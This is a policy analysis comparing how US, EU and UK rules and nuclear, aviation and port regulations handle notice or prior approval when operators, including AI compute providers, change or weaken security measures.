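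Under section 7.304(c), a provider would have to notify the department, but not get its permission, if a material change to its CIP "has been implemented" between certifications. The clause's examples are material changes in the methods of verifying identity and in the procedures for unverified accounts. The duty would apply whether the change made checks stricter or looser. The clause sets no deadline for notice, before or after the change, and does not list what the notice must contain. The rule's definitions do not include "material change".

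The Bureau of Industry and Security's official explanation of the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes a broader duty for providers to report any updates to their CIPs. This would end arguments over which changes are material, but providers would have to send a notice even when they corrected a phone number.

In a hypothetical case, a provider stops checking passports by live video on March 1 and starts accepting uploaded scans. The next day, a barred buyer opens an account with a forged scan. The provider reports the new method on March 31, and the department asks for the written CIP, which the provider has ten calendar days to supply. The buyer could therefore use the provider's computing for more than five weeks before an official reads the new procedure. If the department then finds that the procedure doesn't meet the rule, the provider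 gets a "reasonable time" to fix it.

The department might also find nothing wrong, because it would check the CIP against the rule's minimum requirements, not against the provider's previous CIP, and scans may be enough for a "reasonable belief". In that case, the provider would have weakened its verification and reported the change properly, and the department could at most recommend an improvement.

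The proposal does call for advance notice in other situations. A new provider would have to notify the department before giving any foreign customer an account, and an existing provider would have to notify it before supplying a new foreign reseller. The department also asked for comments on whether it should "receive and approve all CIPs", so it had at least considered requiring approval.

Some providers could be exempted from the CIP requirements by setting up a program to deter abuse of their services, if the Secretary of Commerce judged the program good enough. They would then have to report significant changes to the program, apparently through an annual notification, so the department might not hear of a change for months. But the department could revoke the exemption at any time.

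The proposal covers only customer verification, so a provider could dismiss its guards or stop replacing its encryption keys without telling the department. It also seems to exclude companies that build clusters only for their own use, because it applies to services offered to customers.

### What the proposal would have cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure covers a core group of providers that sell directly to customers. The high figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a 2020 census count. The Bureau had no data on how many of these resell cloud services, but it thought that most did not, so the true number is probably much closer to 25.

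It expected an operations manager to spend between half a week and two weeks on each CIP update, and a lawyer to spend two or three days reviewing it. The low estimate assumes one update a year. The high estimate adds two more for major changes, for a total of up to six weeks of the manager's time and nine days of the lawyer's. Across all firms, updates would cost between $97,440 and $72.8 million a year, out of a total of $270,672 to $171.7 million for the rule.

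These estimates are a poor guide to how long notice itself would take, because an update includes a review of the provider's services and of new threats. A provider that had already decided to change its identity checks would need much less time to notify the department.

The cost to the government may matter more, since notices are useful only if officials read them. The Bureau assumed that two officials would each spend an average of 10 hours reviewing each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. It put the total at $409,200, but those numbers multiply to $1,023,000. Even the higher sum is small for a national security program, but 20 hours of staff time per notification is a constraint if every minor update produces one.

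### The status of the proposal

The Commerce Department has not finalized the proposal and does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. When the comment period closed in April 2024, Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of that year and thought complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop them.

The rule was still on the department's agenda that December, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). It was missing from the list of rules in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), which covered the department's spring 2025 agenda. That list includes a separate rule on cloud computing products, which is about supply chains. Leaving a rule off an agenda does not withdraw it, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents,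 lists the department's proposal as not yet enacted. The proposal is probably best described as pending but dormant, and no US provider has a duty to report CIP changes under it.

### FedRAMP's move from approval to notice

FedRAMP certification lets federal agencies use a cloud service without each repeating the whole security review. Until recently, providers needed an agency's approval for most significant changes to a certified service. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, now kept only for reference, describes the old process. The provider first met the responsible agency official to discuss the change and its likely effect on security. Unless they agreed that the change was routine, the provider wrote a formal request and hired an independent assessor, who wrote a plan for testing it. The official had to approve both the request and the plan before the provider could make the change. The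 assessor then tested the result, and the official could accept it or require the provider either to fix it or to return to the previous version.

In April 2025 FedRAMP proposed replacing most of this approval process with notice. Its *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* called the process a "devastating bottleneck". It argued that approval slowed the government's access to new features, raised costs and pushed providers into running separate versions of their services for government customers. It claimed that approval also made services less secure by delaying improvements. It also argued that if 30 agencies use the same cloud, one agency's official should not be able to block an improvement that the other 29 want.

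FedRAMP concluded that an agency accepting a cloud service also accepts that the provider will keep changing it. Officials should look at overall risk and leave engineering decisions to the provider and its assessor.

The draft gives no figures on how long approvals took or how many improvements they delayed, so it relies on FedRAMP's own experience of running the program. That experience is some evidence, but nearly all the draft's reasons concern changes that improve a service. Delay harms an agency much less when the provider wants to remove a control than when the agency is waiting for a security fix, and the draft does not treat the removal of controls separately.

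The draft gave outsiders more control over large changes than the final 2026 rules do. It would have required the assessor's agreement to any large change, as well as discussion with agencies at two consecutive monthly meetings. Under the final rules, a provider should involve an assessor beforehand if the change needs human review, but it does not need the assessor's agreement.

### FedRAMP's 2026 rules

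The current rules are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which took effect in stages from July. Providers that already hold a certification may follow them now and must do so from January 2027, though many have a grace period until June.

Under FedRAMP, a provider asks a fixed series of questions about each planned change. It first asks whether the change is significant, meaning likely to have a substantive effect on security or privacy. If it is, the provider asks whether the change would move the whole service into a different certification class, which would require a new assessment. If it would not, the provider asks whether the change is routine and recurring, and then whether it is "transformative". Any other significant change is "adaptive".

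| Class | Examples | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary software patches, added capacity, updated firewall rules | None |
| Adaptive | A complicated operating system upgrade, a swap of one scanning tool for a similar one | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data center, replacing the system that manages the servers | Initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and final plans at least 10 before, then further notices within 5 business days after finishing and within 5 after testing |

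FedRAMP expects most changes that don't happen regularly to be adaptive. Transformative changes are rare. A small provider may go years without one, but the largest may make several a year.

Each notice must describe the change, state its type and why the provider classified it that way, and explain why the provider is making the change and how it affects customers. It must also include a schedule, a copy of the business or security impact analysis, and the name of the person who approved the change. For an adaptive change, the provider also summarizes any new risks it has found. For a transformative change, agencies get a summary of likely security effects with the first notice, six weeks before the change, and the assessor's report, if there is one, after testing. Section 7.304(c) of the Commerce proposal would require far less information.

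In an emergency, a provider may make any significant change, even a transformative one, without following the notice rules first. It must send all the required material afterwards and complete any appropriate assessment. This lets a provider isolate a hacked system immediately. But the exception sets no deadline for the late notice and doesn't require the provider to restore a control it switched off during the emergency, so the control could stay off for a long time before agencies hear about it.

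FedRAMP may still require a provider under a formal corrective action plan to wait longer than the normal notice period or to submit significant changes for approval in advance. Providers in good standing therefore have more freedom to make changes, which gives them all a reason to report properly.

### A loosened firewall rule

FedRAMP's classes mostly reflect how large and unusual a change is, not whether it makes the service more or less secure. Suppose a firewall allows only 20 administrators' computers to reach the machines that manage an AI cluster. To save time, an engineer changes one rule so that all 5,000 office computers can reach them. An attacker who takes over any office computer can now try to break into the management machines.

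The change is significant because it clearly affects security, but it doesn't alter the service's certification class. The provider then asks whether the change is routine. FedRAMP lists updating firewall rules as an example of a routine change. The change also passes the three tests for routine operations, because staff make such changes in their normal duties, it doesn't interrupt service and it doesn't need an executive's approval. The provider can therefore stop there and notify nobody, without assessing whether the change alters the service's risk profile, which is one of the tests for a transformative change.

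A careful provider might classify the change differently. FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, draft guidance from May 2025, warned providers not to use its examples as a checklist and expected "reasonable, defensible, and documented" decisions. Opening a management network to a whole company is hard to defend as routine upkeep. But the guidance also made the provider "solely responsible" for choosing the class, and a provider that wants to avoid giving notice can cite an official example. Even if it chose the adaptive class, it would notify agencies only after making the change.

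A provider might not recognize some weakenings as changes. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021. Under the 2026 rules, that decision could not have counted as routine because it was not a regular activity, and it would probably have been adaptive. But a provider has to evaluate a decision before classifying it, and a team that merely stops doing something may see nothing to evaluate. Small reductions classed as routine can also add up without any notice recording them.

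Some security improvements require long notice. A provider that replaces an old server management system with a more secure one must tell agencies six weeks ahead, because the project is large. That may be sensible, since large migrations can go wrong, but agencies therefore can't assume that long notice means security will weaken, or that no notice means it hasn't weakened.

The electronic form has the same gap. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification (SCN-CSO-INF)* (2026), a template for machine-readable notices, offers two types of change, adaptive and transformative, and has no field for whether the change strengthens or weakens protection. It requires only the type, a short description and a link to the provider's certification documents. The written rules still require the impact analysis, where an official may find the answer, but an agency with hundreds of notices could not use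 the form to pick out those that report a weakening. One extra field would make that possible if providers filled it in honestly.

### How much AI compute FedRAMP covers

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much AI compute FedRAMP covers. Its notice rules apply only to providers that hold a FedRAMP certification, and only to changes to the certified service. An AI cloud with no federal customers has no reason to get certified, and neither does a company that trains models on its own chips for its own use, since it sells no cloud service. The AI examples in the rules concern software. Adding a model to an approved AI service counts as an adaptive change, while adding a new AI feature that trains on federal data counts as a transformative one.

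The notice rules could also affect systems used for non-government work where agencies and private customers share data centers. US policy, as FedRAMP quotes it, is not to push providers into building separate services for the government. If an AI developer rents chips in a building that also houses a certified service, a planned change to the shared management system might require 30 business days' notice. The federal agencies would receive that notice, but the rules don't entitle the developer to it.

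## Prior approval: the nuclear example and others

A prior-approval rule requires an operator to get an authority's approval before making some security changes. The US rule for nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 50.54(p), requires approval only for changes that would make a plant's security less effective. A plant can make other changes to its security plan without approval if it reports them within two months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote the rule for reactors, not data centers, but in applying it has had to decide many times whether a particular change weakened security.

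### How the nuclear rule works

Before operating a reactor, a company must get the NRC's approval for four plans, which cover physical security, guard training, the response to an attack, and cybersecurity. According to *Security Plan Changes* (2024), the NRC's inspection procedure, these plans make up the plant's "security plan". The NRC's *Conditions of licenses* makes nearly every paragraph of section 50.54 a condition of each reactor's operating license, so a company that ignores paragraph (p) violates its license.

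NRC guidance requires a plant to apply for a license amendment and wait for approval before making a change that would decrease the "safeguards effectiveness" of any of the four plans. The plant can make other changes without approval but must send the NRC a description within two months. The NRC's *Change to physical security and safeguards contingency plans* applies the same test to sites that store spent nuclear fuel, and requires them to keep records of changes made without prior approval for three years. The NRC's recent rules for new kinds of reactors, in eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, use the same test and two-month deadline.

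This puts the overall-effectiveness definition of weakening into law. A plant may therefore drop a control if it can still defeat the attackers described in the design basis threat, but the change must also comply with every regulation and suit the site's size, location and other features.

The plant's operator decides whether a change needs approval and has an incentive to decide that it doesn't, because an amendment means paperwork and delay. But the operator remains responsible for the decision, and the NRC can challenge it later.

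### The screening questions

Plants did not apply the rule consistently at first. In the early 1990s an NRC review group recommended that plants make more changes without approval, and the agency's staff decided to clarify the rule rather than rewrite it. The clarification appeared in draft as the NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; 10 CFR 50.54(p) Process for Changes to Security Plans* (1995). It suggested that a plant ask three questions about each change:

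1. Does the change remove or contradict anything that the regulations require?
2. Would it lower the overall performance of the security system against the design basis threat?
3. Does it alter a commitment that is unique to this site?

A plant that could answer no to all three, and explain why, could make the change without approval. The form was voluntary.

To answer the draft's third question, a plant had to consider why it had made a commitment and whether the commitment compensated for something else. For example, a plant might have promised extra patrols along a stretch of fence that its cameras cover badly. Someone who knew only the general requirements could cut those patrols and see no harm in it. At a compute provider, two teams might each relax a control because the other team's control is strict. Asking the same question could reveal this, but only if somebody had recorded the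 reasons for both controls.

The NRC issued the final letter, Generic Letter 95-08, on October 31, 1995 (NRC 1995). It replaced the letter with a revision in 2014 (NRC 2014) and withdrew that revision in June 2017 (NRC, *Generic Letters*). The rule itself stayed in force. The examples in the 1995 draft are therefore useful as a record of how the regulator reasoned, but a plant could not rely on them today.

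### Changes that plants could make alone

One of the draft's ten acceptable changes concerned a vehicle gate. Some security plans required two armed officers at the gate whenever it was open. The NRC accepted a change to one armed officer, who would open the gate and search the vehicle, if alarm station staff watched on camera. Without a camera, the plant still needed two officers, but only one had to be armed.

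The camera is a compensating measure. The person watching it can send armed responders, and the NRC thought that person would be better placed to do so than a second officer at the gate. It also judged that a second armed officer added little deterrence, if any. These arguments are reasonable, but the draft contains no test results to support them and does not discuss dishonest officers. A bribed guard can do a poor search more easily on camera than with a colleague standing beside the truck.

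Another acceptable change reduced patrols inside the fence to two per eight-hour shift, no more than four hours apart. If a plant had previously patrolled every hour, a package hidden by an intruder would have sat for half an hour on average before the next patrol, and an hour at most. After the change, the average would be two hours and the maximum four.

The NRC nevertheless counted this as no decrease in effectiveness. It argued that extra patrols added little because all employees were trained to report suspicious people and objects, and that its earlier guidance had accepted a patrol every four hours. It compared the change with that guidance, not with the plant's previous patrols. Yet in the same draft, the NRC warned plants that some of the guidance was out of date and that guidance is not a requirement, so the guidance is a weak basis for deciding that a patrol every four hours is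 frequent enough.

One change the NRC accepted included a good way to stop small delays from adding up. Plants had to repeat security audits and weapons training every year, and the change let them do so up to 25% late. With only that limit, a plant could have stretched every interval to 15 months, or 45 months for three. The change therefore also capped the total length of any three consecutive intervals at 3.25 times the normal interval, or 39 months. A compute provider could use the same formula for replacing keys or reviewing who has administrator access.

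### Changes that needed approval

The draft also listed ten changes that the NRC had found to decrease effectiveness. One would have eliminated the secondary alarm station, the backup room where staff monitor alarms and call for help. Regulations required a second station, so a plant would have needed an exemption to close it.

A second proposal would have let an alarm station operator decide whether failed intrusion sensors needed a compensating measure. The change would have made compensation optional when the regulations required it, even though the operator might well have made sensible decisions and security would have been no worse on most days. Similarly, a plant could not wait 72 hours to compensate for missing protection at a vital door when only the lock still worked.

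One plant submitted a change that did not specify which security posts would be armed. The NRC assumed that effectiveness had decreased and told the plant to resubmit the change with the posts identified. Similarly, if a compute provider replaces "six guards on each shift" with "adequate staffing", an authority could treat the vague wording as a weakening until the provider gives a number.

Eight of the ten changes conflicted with a specific provision of the regulations, such as the minimum number of armed responders or the rules on escorting vehicles. The other two were the vague plan and a change to weapons qualification. Reviewers could have identified the eight with the first screening question, without estimating how well the plant would withstand an attack. In these examples, at least, the rule depended heavily on detailed minimum requirements.

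The NRC has also decided in advance which changes plants can make on their own. In 1996 it reconsidered some protections against insiders, and its *Reconsideration of Nuclear Power Plant Security Requirements Associated with an Internal Threat* identified four areas in which plants could revise their plans. The NRC told plants that some of these revisions would need an amendment and that they could make others without one. Under this approach the regulator classifies changes instead of the company, but it can do so only for changes it has anticipated.

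### The plant with 15 armed responders

The NRC's 2024 procedure describes a plant with 15 armed responders, the guards who would fight off an attack. The regulations require ten. The plant may cut its force to ten without approval if it evaluates the site and finds that it would still meet the physical security requirements and that the cut would not harm its ability to detect, assess, intercept or neutralize attackers.

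The procedure uses the regulatory requirements as the baseline, not the plant's past practice, so if the plant loses a third of its 15 responders, that is not automatically a decrease in effectiveness. A company that exceeds the minimum can later return to it.

The procedure is less clear about how much protection the plant may lose before it needs approval. One passage rules out any "adverse impact" on the plant's ability to protect against the design basis threat. Under another, effectiveness is lost when the plant reduces its capabilities without compensating and can no longer ensure that its protection works. Suppose a plant cuts its responders from 15 to ten, which lowers the share of simulated attacks that fail from 97% to 93%, and that 90% is good enough. The plant would need approval under the first passage, because its defense has become worse, but not under the second, because its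 defense is still adequate. The procedure doesn't give a percentage that would settle the matter.

Inspectors review plan changes once a year, checking whether the plant reported each change within two months and whether its copy of the plan matches the latest version in the NRC's secure files. They examine selected changes in depth. For these, they can ask for the evidence behind the plant's evaluation, such as drill records or an analysis of bomb blasts, and they can walk the site and interview guards. They skip purely administrative edits.

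Under the procedure, inspectors also watch for several changes that together weaken the protections the license depends on. To prepare, they read the version of the plan in force at the last inspection. Comparing it with the current plan would show a year's worth of cuts. Cuts spread over several years are harder to see, and the procedure relies on inspectors knowing what the plant changed in earlier years.

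Inspectors are supposed to read the revised plans, check the evidence and walk the site in 6 to 8 hours per plant, even if the plant has made several changes. That is not long, though inspectors who expect to need more time can ask headquarters for help, and headquarters also screens changes itself.

Passing an inspection does not count as approval of a plant's changes. The procedure's model wording for inspection reports states that the changes remain open to future inspection "in their entirety". This protects the public if an inspector misses something. It also leaves the operator unsure whether it can rely on a change it made years ago, so a cautious operator may prefer to apply for an amendment.

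### The 2026 proposal

In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its security rules, following an order from President Trump to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. The proposal by NRC (2026) does not amend 50.54(p), so reactor operators would still need approval for changes that decrease effectiveness and have to report other changes within two months. But the proposal would alter many of the requirements that serve as the baseline.

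The most relevant change would remove the minimum of ten armed responders. Each plant would instead work out how many it needs and write the number into its plan. Existing plants could adopt the new requirements through the 50.54(p) process, and the NRC would check the results by inspection. A plant could then apparently go below ten responders without approval if its own analysis found that fewer were enough. In 1995, the NRC listed such a cut among the changes that needed an exemption.

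Some minimum requirements would remain. Plants would need two staffed alarm stations, and measures to compensate for broken equipment would have to provide equivalent protection. A plant would need prior approval to rely entirely on the police or other armed responders from outside.

Removing fixed numbers has advantages. A new reactor that is hard to sabotage may not need ten armed responders, and the NRC argues that plants can use better technology if the rules don't prescribe old methods. But the first screening question becomes much less useful when there are fewer specific requirements to contradict, so more decisions depend on the plant's estimate of its own effectiveness. The proposal would also reduce the evidence for judging those estimates. It would cut the required tactical drills from four a year to two, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years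 instead of every year, though each plant would still hold at least one full mock attack a year.

The proposal would give sites that store spent fuel 12 months to report a change, instead of two. The NRC considers this safe because the reports cover only changes that do not decrease effectiveness. That is true only if sites have classified their changes correctly, and the reports are one way the NRC finds out whether they have.

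The rule was still a proposal when the comment period closed on July 27, 2026. It would take effect 30 days after the NRC published a final version, and until then plants must keep at least ten armed responders.

### Other ways to require approval

The NRC's rules for new reactors, as set out in eCFR, apply a stricter test to changes in the quality assurance program, the plant's system for making sure that work is done properly. A plant needs approval to reduce any commitment the NRC has already accepted, even if the program as a whole would work just as well. The rules list several harmless changes that don't count as reductions, such as adopting a newer standard that the NRC has approved. A compute rule could use a similar list to let providers replace passwords with physical security keys without prior approval.

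If the NRC doesn't answer a request to change the quality assurance program within 60 days, the plant may treat the change as accepted. The regulator therefore can't block a change by not answering, but it may let changes through unread if it is overloaded. For example, if an office can review 100 requests in 60 days and receives 150 at once, 50 take effect without a decision.

Under the same rules, the test for a change to an emergency plan is whether it reduces the plant's ability to perform a particular function in a radiological emergency. A plant that makes a change without prior approval must report it within 30 days and include a summary of its analysis. This report is more useful than the one for security changes, which only has to describe the change.

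Rules for protecting classified information sort changes partly by type. The NRC's examples of changes that need prior approval include moving classified work from one room to another, even temporarily. The agency wants to see the new room first, even if the move might improve protection. The company can make minor changes that don't affect security and submit them within 30 days.

Under 33 CFR 105.415, a port facility that wants to amend its security plan must apply at least 30 days before the change. The Captain of the Port, the local Coast Guard commander, decides whether to approve the amendment and can accept a shorter notice period. Under 49 CFR 1542.105, an airport must apply to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) at least 45 days ahead, unless the agency allows less time. A TSA official then has 30 days to answer. The baseline is again the legal requirement, so the official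 can approve the amendment if it still provides the security that the regulations require.

| Plan | Changes that need approval | Timing of approval | Urgent or unapproved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant security | Those that decrease safeguards effectiveness | The plant waits for a license amendment | Report within two months |
| Quality assurance at new reactors | Those that reduce accepted commitments | Automatic after 60 days without an answer | Submitted later if they reduce no commitment |
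| Port facility security | Amendments to the approved plan | Application at least 30 days ahead | Extra measures allowed at once, with rapid notice |
| Airport security | Amendments to the approved program | Application at least 45 days ahead | Notice within 6 hours of discovering changed conditions |

The port rule's emergency provision lets a facility that faces an urgent threat add measures that are not in its plan, but does not let it remove any. The facility must tell the Captain of the Port by the fastest practical means what it has done, why, and for how long. FedRAMP's emergency exception, by contrast, covers any significant change.

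Airports have a further duty that nearly solves the problem of security weakening while the written program stays the same. Under 49 CFR 1542.107, an airport must notify the TSA within six hours of discovering a change in the conditions its program describes, including its security measures, its staffing or the layout of certain areas. It must also describe its interim measures for maintaining security, which the TSA must find acceptable. If the new conditions will last 60 days or more, the airport must propose an amendment within 30 days of discovering them. An airport whose guards stop turning up must therefore report it, even if its written program hasn't changed. The TSA can also impose an emergency amendment with immediate effect.

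### Would approval work for compute providers?

The nuclear rule governs changes to a plan that the regulator has already approved. Most compute providers have no such plan and need no license to operate, so an authority would first have to review each provider's current security. It would also need minimum requirements. If lawmakers copied 50.54(p) without them, the first screening question would rarely stop a change. If they set the minimum low, a provider with excellent security could weaken it substantially and still report no decrease.

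Scale is the next difficulty. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC estimated that 56 organizations a year would respond to the paperwork requirements of its physical protection rules. Inspecting each one for eight hours would take 448 hours, about a quarter of one official's working year. Cloud companies have many more sites and change their systems constantly.

A cloud company with 100 data centers that makes one significant security change a week at each would make 5,200 changes a year. If each took 20 hours to review, as the Commerce Department assumed for notifications under its customer-verification proposal, reviewing them all would take 104,000 hours, or the work of about 58 officials. If only changes that weaken security needed advance review, and those were one in 50, the total would fall to 104 changes and 2,080 hours, little more than one official's work.

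Requiring approval only for changes that weaken security therefore keeps the workload manageable, but it lets the provider decide which changes those are. If the provider wrongly classifies half of its weakenings as harmless, 52 of them end up among 5,148 changes that nobody reviewed beforehand. The authority would have to sample those changes, much as nuclear inspectors do, but from a far larger number.

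The comparison is more favorable for some kinds of policy. Cloud companies often set one rule for all their sites, so a single decision on administrator access, for example, could cover 100 buildings. Fences, guard posts and entry checks also change much more slowly than software. A rule limited to physical security at the few sites with the largest AI clusters would look fairly similar to the nuclear one.

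Prior approval is harder to apply to cybersecurity, even though the nuclear rule covers it. A plant submits its cybersecurity plan for approval, but the NRC's proposed text would not require it to submit the policies and procedures that carry out the plan. Inspectors would check those during their visits. Similarly, if a compute provider needed approval only for changes to its top-level policy, it could change the underlying technical standards and settings without approval.

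Nuclear plants also measure their security against an attacker defined by the NRC, called the design basis threat, and mock attacks give plants and inspectors some evidence of whether the guards could defeat it. AI compute has no official equivalent, so a provider could assume an attacker so weak that the answer to the second screening question would be no for almost any change. Using the NRC's definition wouldn't help much, because the NRC describes it as focused on non-state actors, and much of the concern about AI data centers is about states. RAND's security levels could define the attacker at the lower end, where experts largely agree.

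Requiring prior approval need not delay improvements. Such delays were part of the reason FedRAMP abandoned most approvals, but the nuclear rule lets a plant make improvements without approval. Under a similar rule, a compute provider could fix a flaw in its login system immediately. Fixes that also remove protection are harder to handle. For example, if attackers are exploiting a flaw in the software that records administrator logins, switching off the software keeps them out but also stops the recording.

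The NRC's proposed security rule has an emergency provision for reactors that would suit this case. A plant could suspend a security measure if public health and safety required it immediately and no adequate, permitted alternative was apparent. At a minimum, a licensed operator would have to approve the suspension. A compute provider could likewise name a senior engineer who may switch off a control in an emergency. The provider could then follow the airport model and tell the authority within hours what it is doing instead.

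## What laws and contracts already require of compute providers

A cloud company in the European Union must review its security policy at least once a year, but it does not have to tell an authority if it weakens the policy. The United States had a stricter rule on paper that required some overseas AI data centers to report material changes promptly, until the Commerce Department removed it in November 2026. Other laws either require providers to report break-ins or cover only companies that develop AI models. The table compares the main laws and one typical contract.

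| Instrument and status | Who it covers | Change that triggers a duty | When, and toward whom | Notice or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU cybersecurity rules (NIS2), in force | Cloud and data center companies that serve others | Any change to software, hardware or settings | Assessment before the change, inside the company | Neither |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law in September 2026 | Data centers above a size threshold | None, only security incidents | Within 24 hours, to the regulator | Notice of incidents |
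| US Data Center Validated End-User program, removed in November 2026 | Approved data centers abroad | Any material change relating to the approval | Promptly, to the Commerce Department | Notice |
| US export licenses, in force | Anyone who made a statement to obtain one | A change in a material fact | Immediately, to the Commerce Department | Notice |
| US remote access rule, in force since November 2026 | Data centers abroad that use advanced US chips | Starting to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese and certain other companies | Before the supply starts, to the Commerce Department | Approval |
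| California's SB 53, in force | Large developers of the most capable AI models | A material change to the developer's safety framework | Within 30 days, to the public | Notice |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary | Developers of the most capable models that signed it | Any update to the safety framework | Within 5 business days, to the EU's AI Office | Notice |
| Google Cloud's standard data terms | Google, toward its customers | A material reduction in security | No notice, because the terms forbid the reduction | Neither |

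### The European Union

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, sets cybersecurity duties for companies in important sectors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies what cloud providers, data center providers and several other kinds of digital company must do. It applies directly in every member state.

A provider's management body, usually its board, must approve the top-level security policy. It must review the policy at least once a year and after significant incidents or significant changes to operations or risks, and document the result. Policies on single topics, such as access control, need approval only from "an appropriate level of management".

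The regulation also covers changes to software, hardware and configurations, not just to the written policy. Before making such a change, a provider has to document it and assess its potential impact in line with its risk assessment. In an emergency it can skip the usual procedure, but it must record the result and explain why it did so. In the earlier example of a loosened firewall rule, the provider could use FedRAMP's list of routine changes as an excuse not to tell anyone. The EU regulation has no exception for routine changes, so the provider would have to write an assessment first, though the assessment would stay in the company's own files.

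Providers must also record several other decisions to accept weaker protection. A provider may leave a security flaw unpatched if the disadvantages of the patch outweigh its benefits, but it must document and substantiate its reasons. The regulation qualifies some of its requirements with phrases such as "where appropriate", and a provider that considers such a requirement inappropriate or infeasible must explain why in writing. NIS2 lets national authorities demand a company's documented policies, so an official could find these records later, but would first need a reason to ask for them.

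The closest thing to a notice rule in the regulation is a requirement that the security policy be "communicated to and acknowledged by" relevant employees and "relevant interested external parties". A large customer could argue that it is one of those parties, but the regulation does not define them or set a deadline for telling them about a change. It encourages providers to warn customers before a security patch interrupts their service, but has no similar provision for changes that make the service less secure.

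Under NIS2, a provider must send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. For a data center provider, any compromise of physical access to a site counts as significant. For a cloud provider, so does a suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of stored data, which would include the theft of a customer's model weights.

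Suppose a provider halves its night guards in March and an intruder gets into the data hall in June. The authority would hear about the intrusion within a day. It might learn about the cut in guards in July, because the final report has to give the likely root cause. If nobody breaks in, the authority may never learn about the cut.

Cloud and data center providers already have a channel for reporting changes to the authority under NIS2. They must report within three months any change to their registered address, contact details or ranges of internet addresses. This requirement does not cover changes in security practice, such as ending patrols of data halls.

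The regulation partly covers the supply chain for AI compute. A cloud provider must monitor changes in its suppliers' cybersecurity practices and act on them where necessary, so it should monitor the company that runs its data center. The European Commission also lists terms that supplier contracts should include where appropriate, such as a right to audit and a duty to report incidents. The list does not include a duty to report weakened security controls, so the cloud provider has to negotiate for one or detect the changes itself.

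NIS2 does not treat a data center that a company runs for its own purposes as a data center service, so an AI developer that builds a cluster only for itself may fall outside these rules. Because the rules concern the protection of systems, they also do not require a provider to assess the change when it loosens its checks on customers.

### The United Kingdom

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would bring data centers under the country's existing cybersecurity regulations as an essential service. The government justifies this partly on the grounds that an outage could affect many companies, since 28% of UK businesses and 62% of large ones rely on data center services.

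As introduced, the UK bill would cover data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the data center only for itself. Large AI clusters use far more than 10 megawatts, so the bill would cover the in-house clusters that the EU leaves out.

The notification duties apply to security incidents. According to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a company would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a report within 72 hours. A data center operator would also have to alert customers who may be affected. That would help a startup whose files an intruder may have copied, but it would not require the operator to tell the startup before removing a security control.

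The bill went to the House of Lords in June 2026 (MLex, *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework*, 2026), and Gowling WLG still described it as a bill on September 10. Even after it passes, most of its effect will depend on later regulations and codes of practice. In *Regulating data centres*, Gowling WLG expects these to give operators time to prepare. They would also be the obvious place to add a duty to report changes that weaken security policies, if the government wanted one.

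### The US program for approved data centers

Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to many countries. Under the Data Center Validated End-User program, which the Commerce Department created in 2024, a data center operator abroad could instead get approval once and then receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, which covers applications under the export regulations, contains the program's rules as of May 2026. These rules came closer than any other US rule to requiring reports of weaker security at AI data centers.

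An applicant had to describe the security of each location, its policies on employees' physical and electronic access, and its plans for cybersecurity, logging, personnel security and incidents. Operators approved for a single country also had to list their current and potential customers. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided on each application within 30 days, and approval had to be unanimous.

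The regulations treated everything in the application as a "continuing representation" of the facts. The operator had to promptly report "any material or substantive change relating to the authorization", even while the committee was still considering the application. Because the application described the operator's security policies, this apparently included material or substantive changes to those policies. The regulations did not define "material" or "promptly", and the operator could report a change after making it.

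The program also set minimum requirements that were unusually specific:

- Server areas could have no windows.
- Each site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system around the perimeter, with a response time of 15 minutes.
- The weights of the most advanced models had to sit on devices that held no other organization's data.
- If an interface allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict access to it.

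An operator had to notify the Bureau whenever it failed to meet a requirement. An independent assessor had to attest each year that the data centers met security controls based on FedRAMP's most demanding level. The duty to report changes would have applied between attestations.

Operators had separate duties to report failures to meet the minimum requirements and material changes from their applications. For example, an operator might promise both a guard patrol and a detection system in its application, then cancel the patrol. It would not have to report a failure, because the minimum required only one of the two. But it would have to report the change from its application if losing the patrol was material. If the application had promised only the detection system, the operator could have added a patrol and later cancelled it without reporting either change.

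Some decisions required longer notice. An operator approved to work in many countries had to tell the Bureau 60 days before moving chips between countries or building a data center in a new one. The Bureau could then require a license or impose conditions. Changes to guards or login rules had no such waiting period.

There is probably little experience of how these detailed security requirements worked in practice. They came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), removed the Data Center Validated End-User authorization at the same time.

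### Export licenses for China and the Gulf

The export license rules still impose a more general duty. Under 15 CFR 764.2(g), every statement a person makes to the Bureau to obtain a license is treated as continuing in effect. If a material fact changes, that person must notify the Bureau in writing immediately on receiving information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know of the change.

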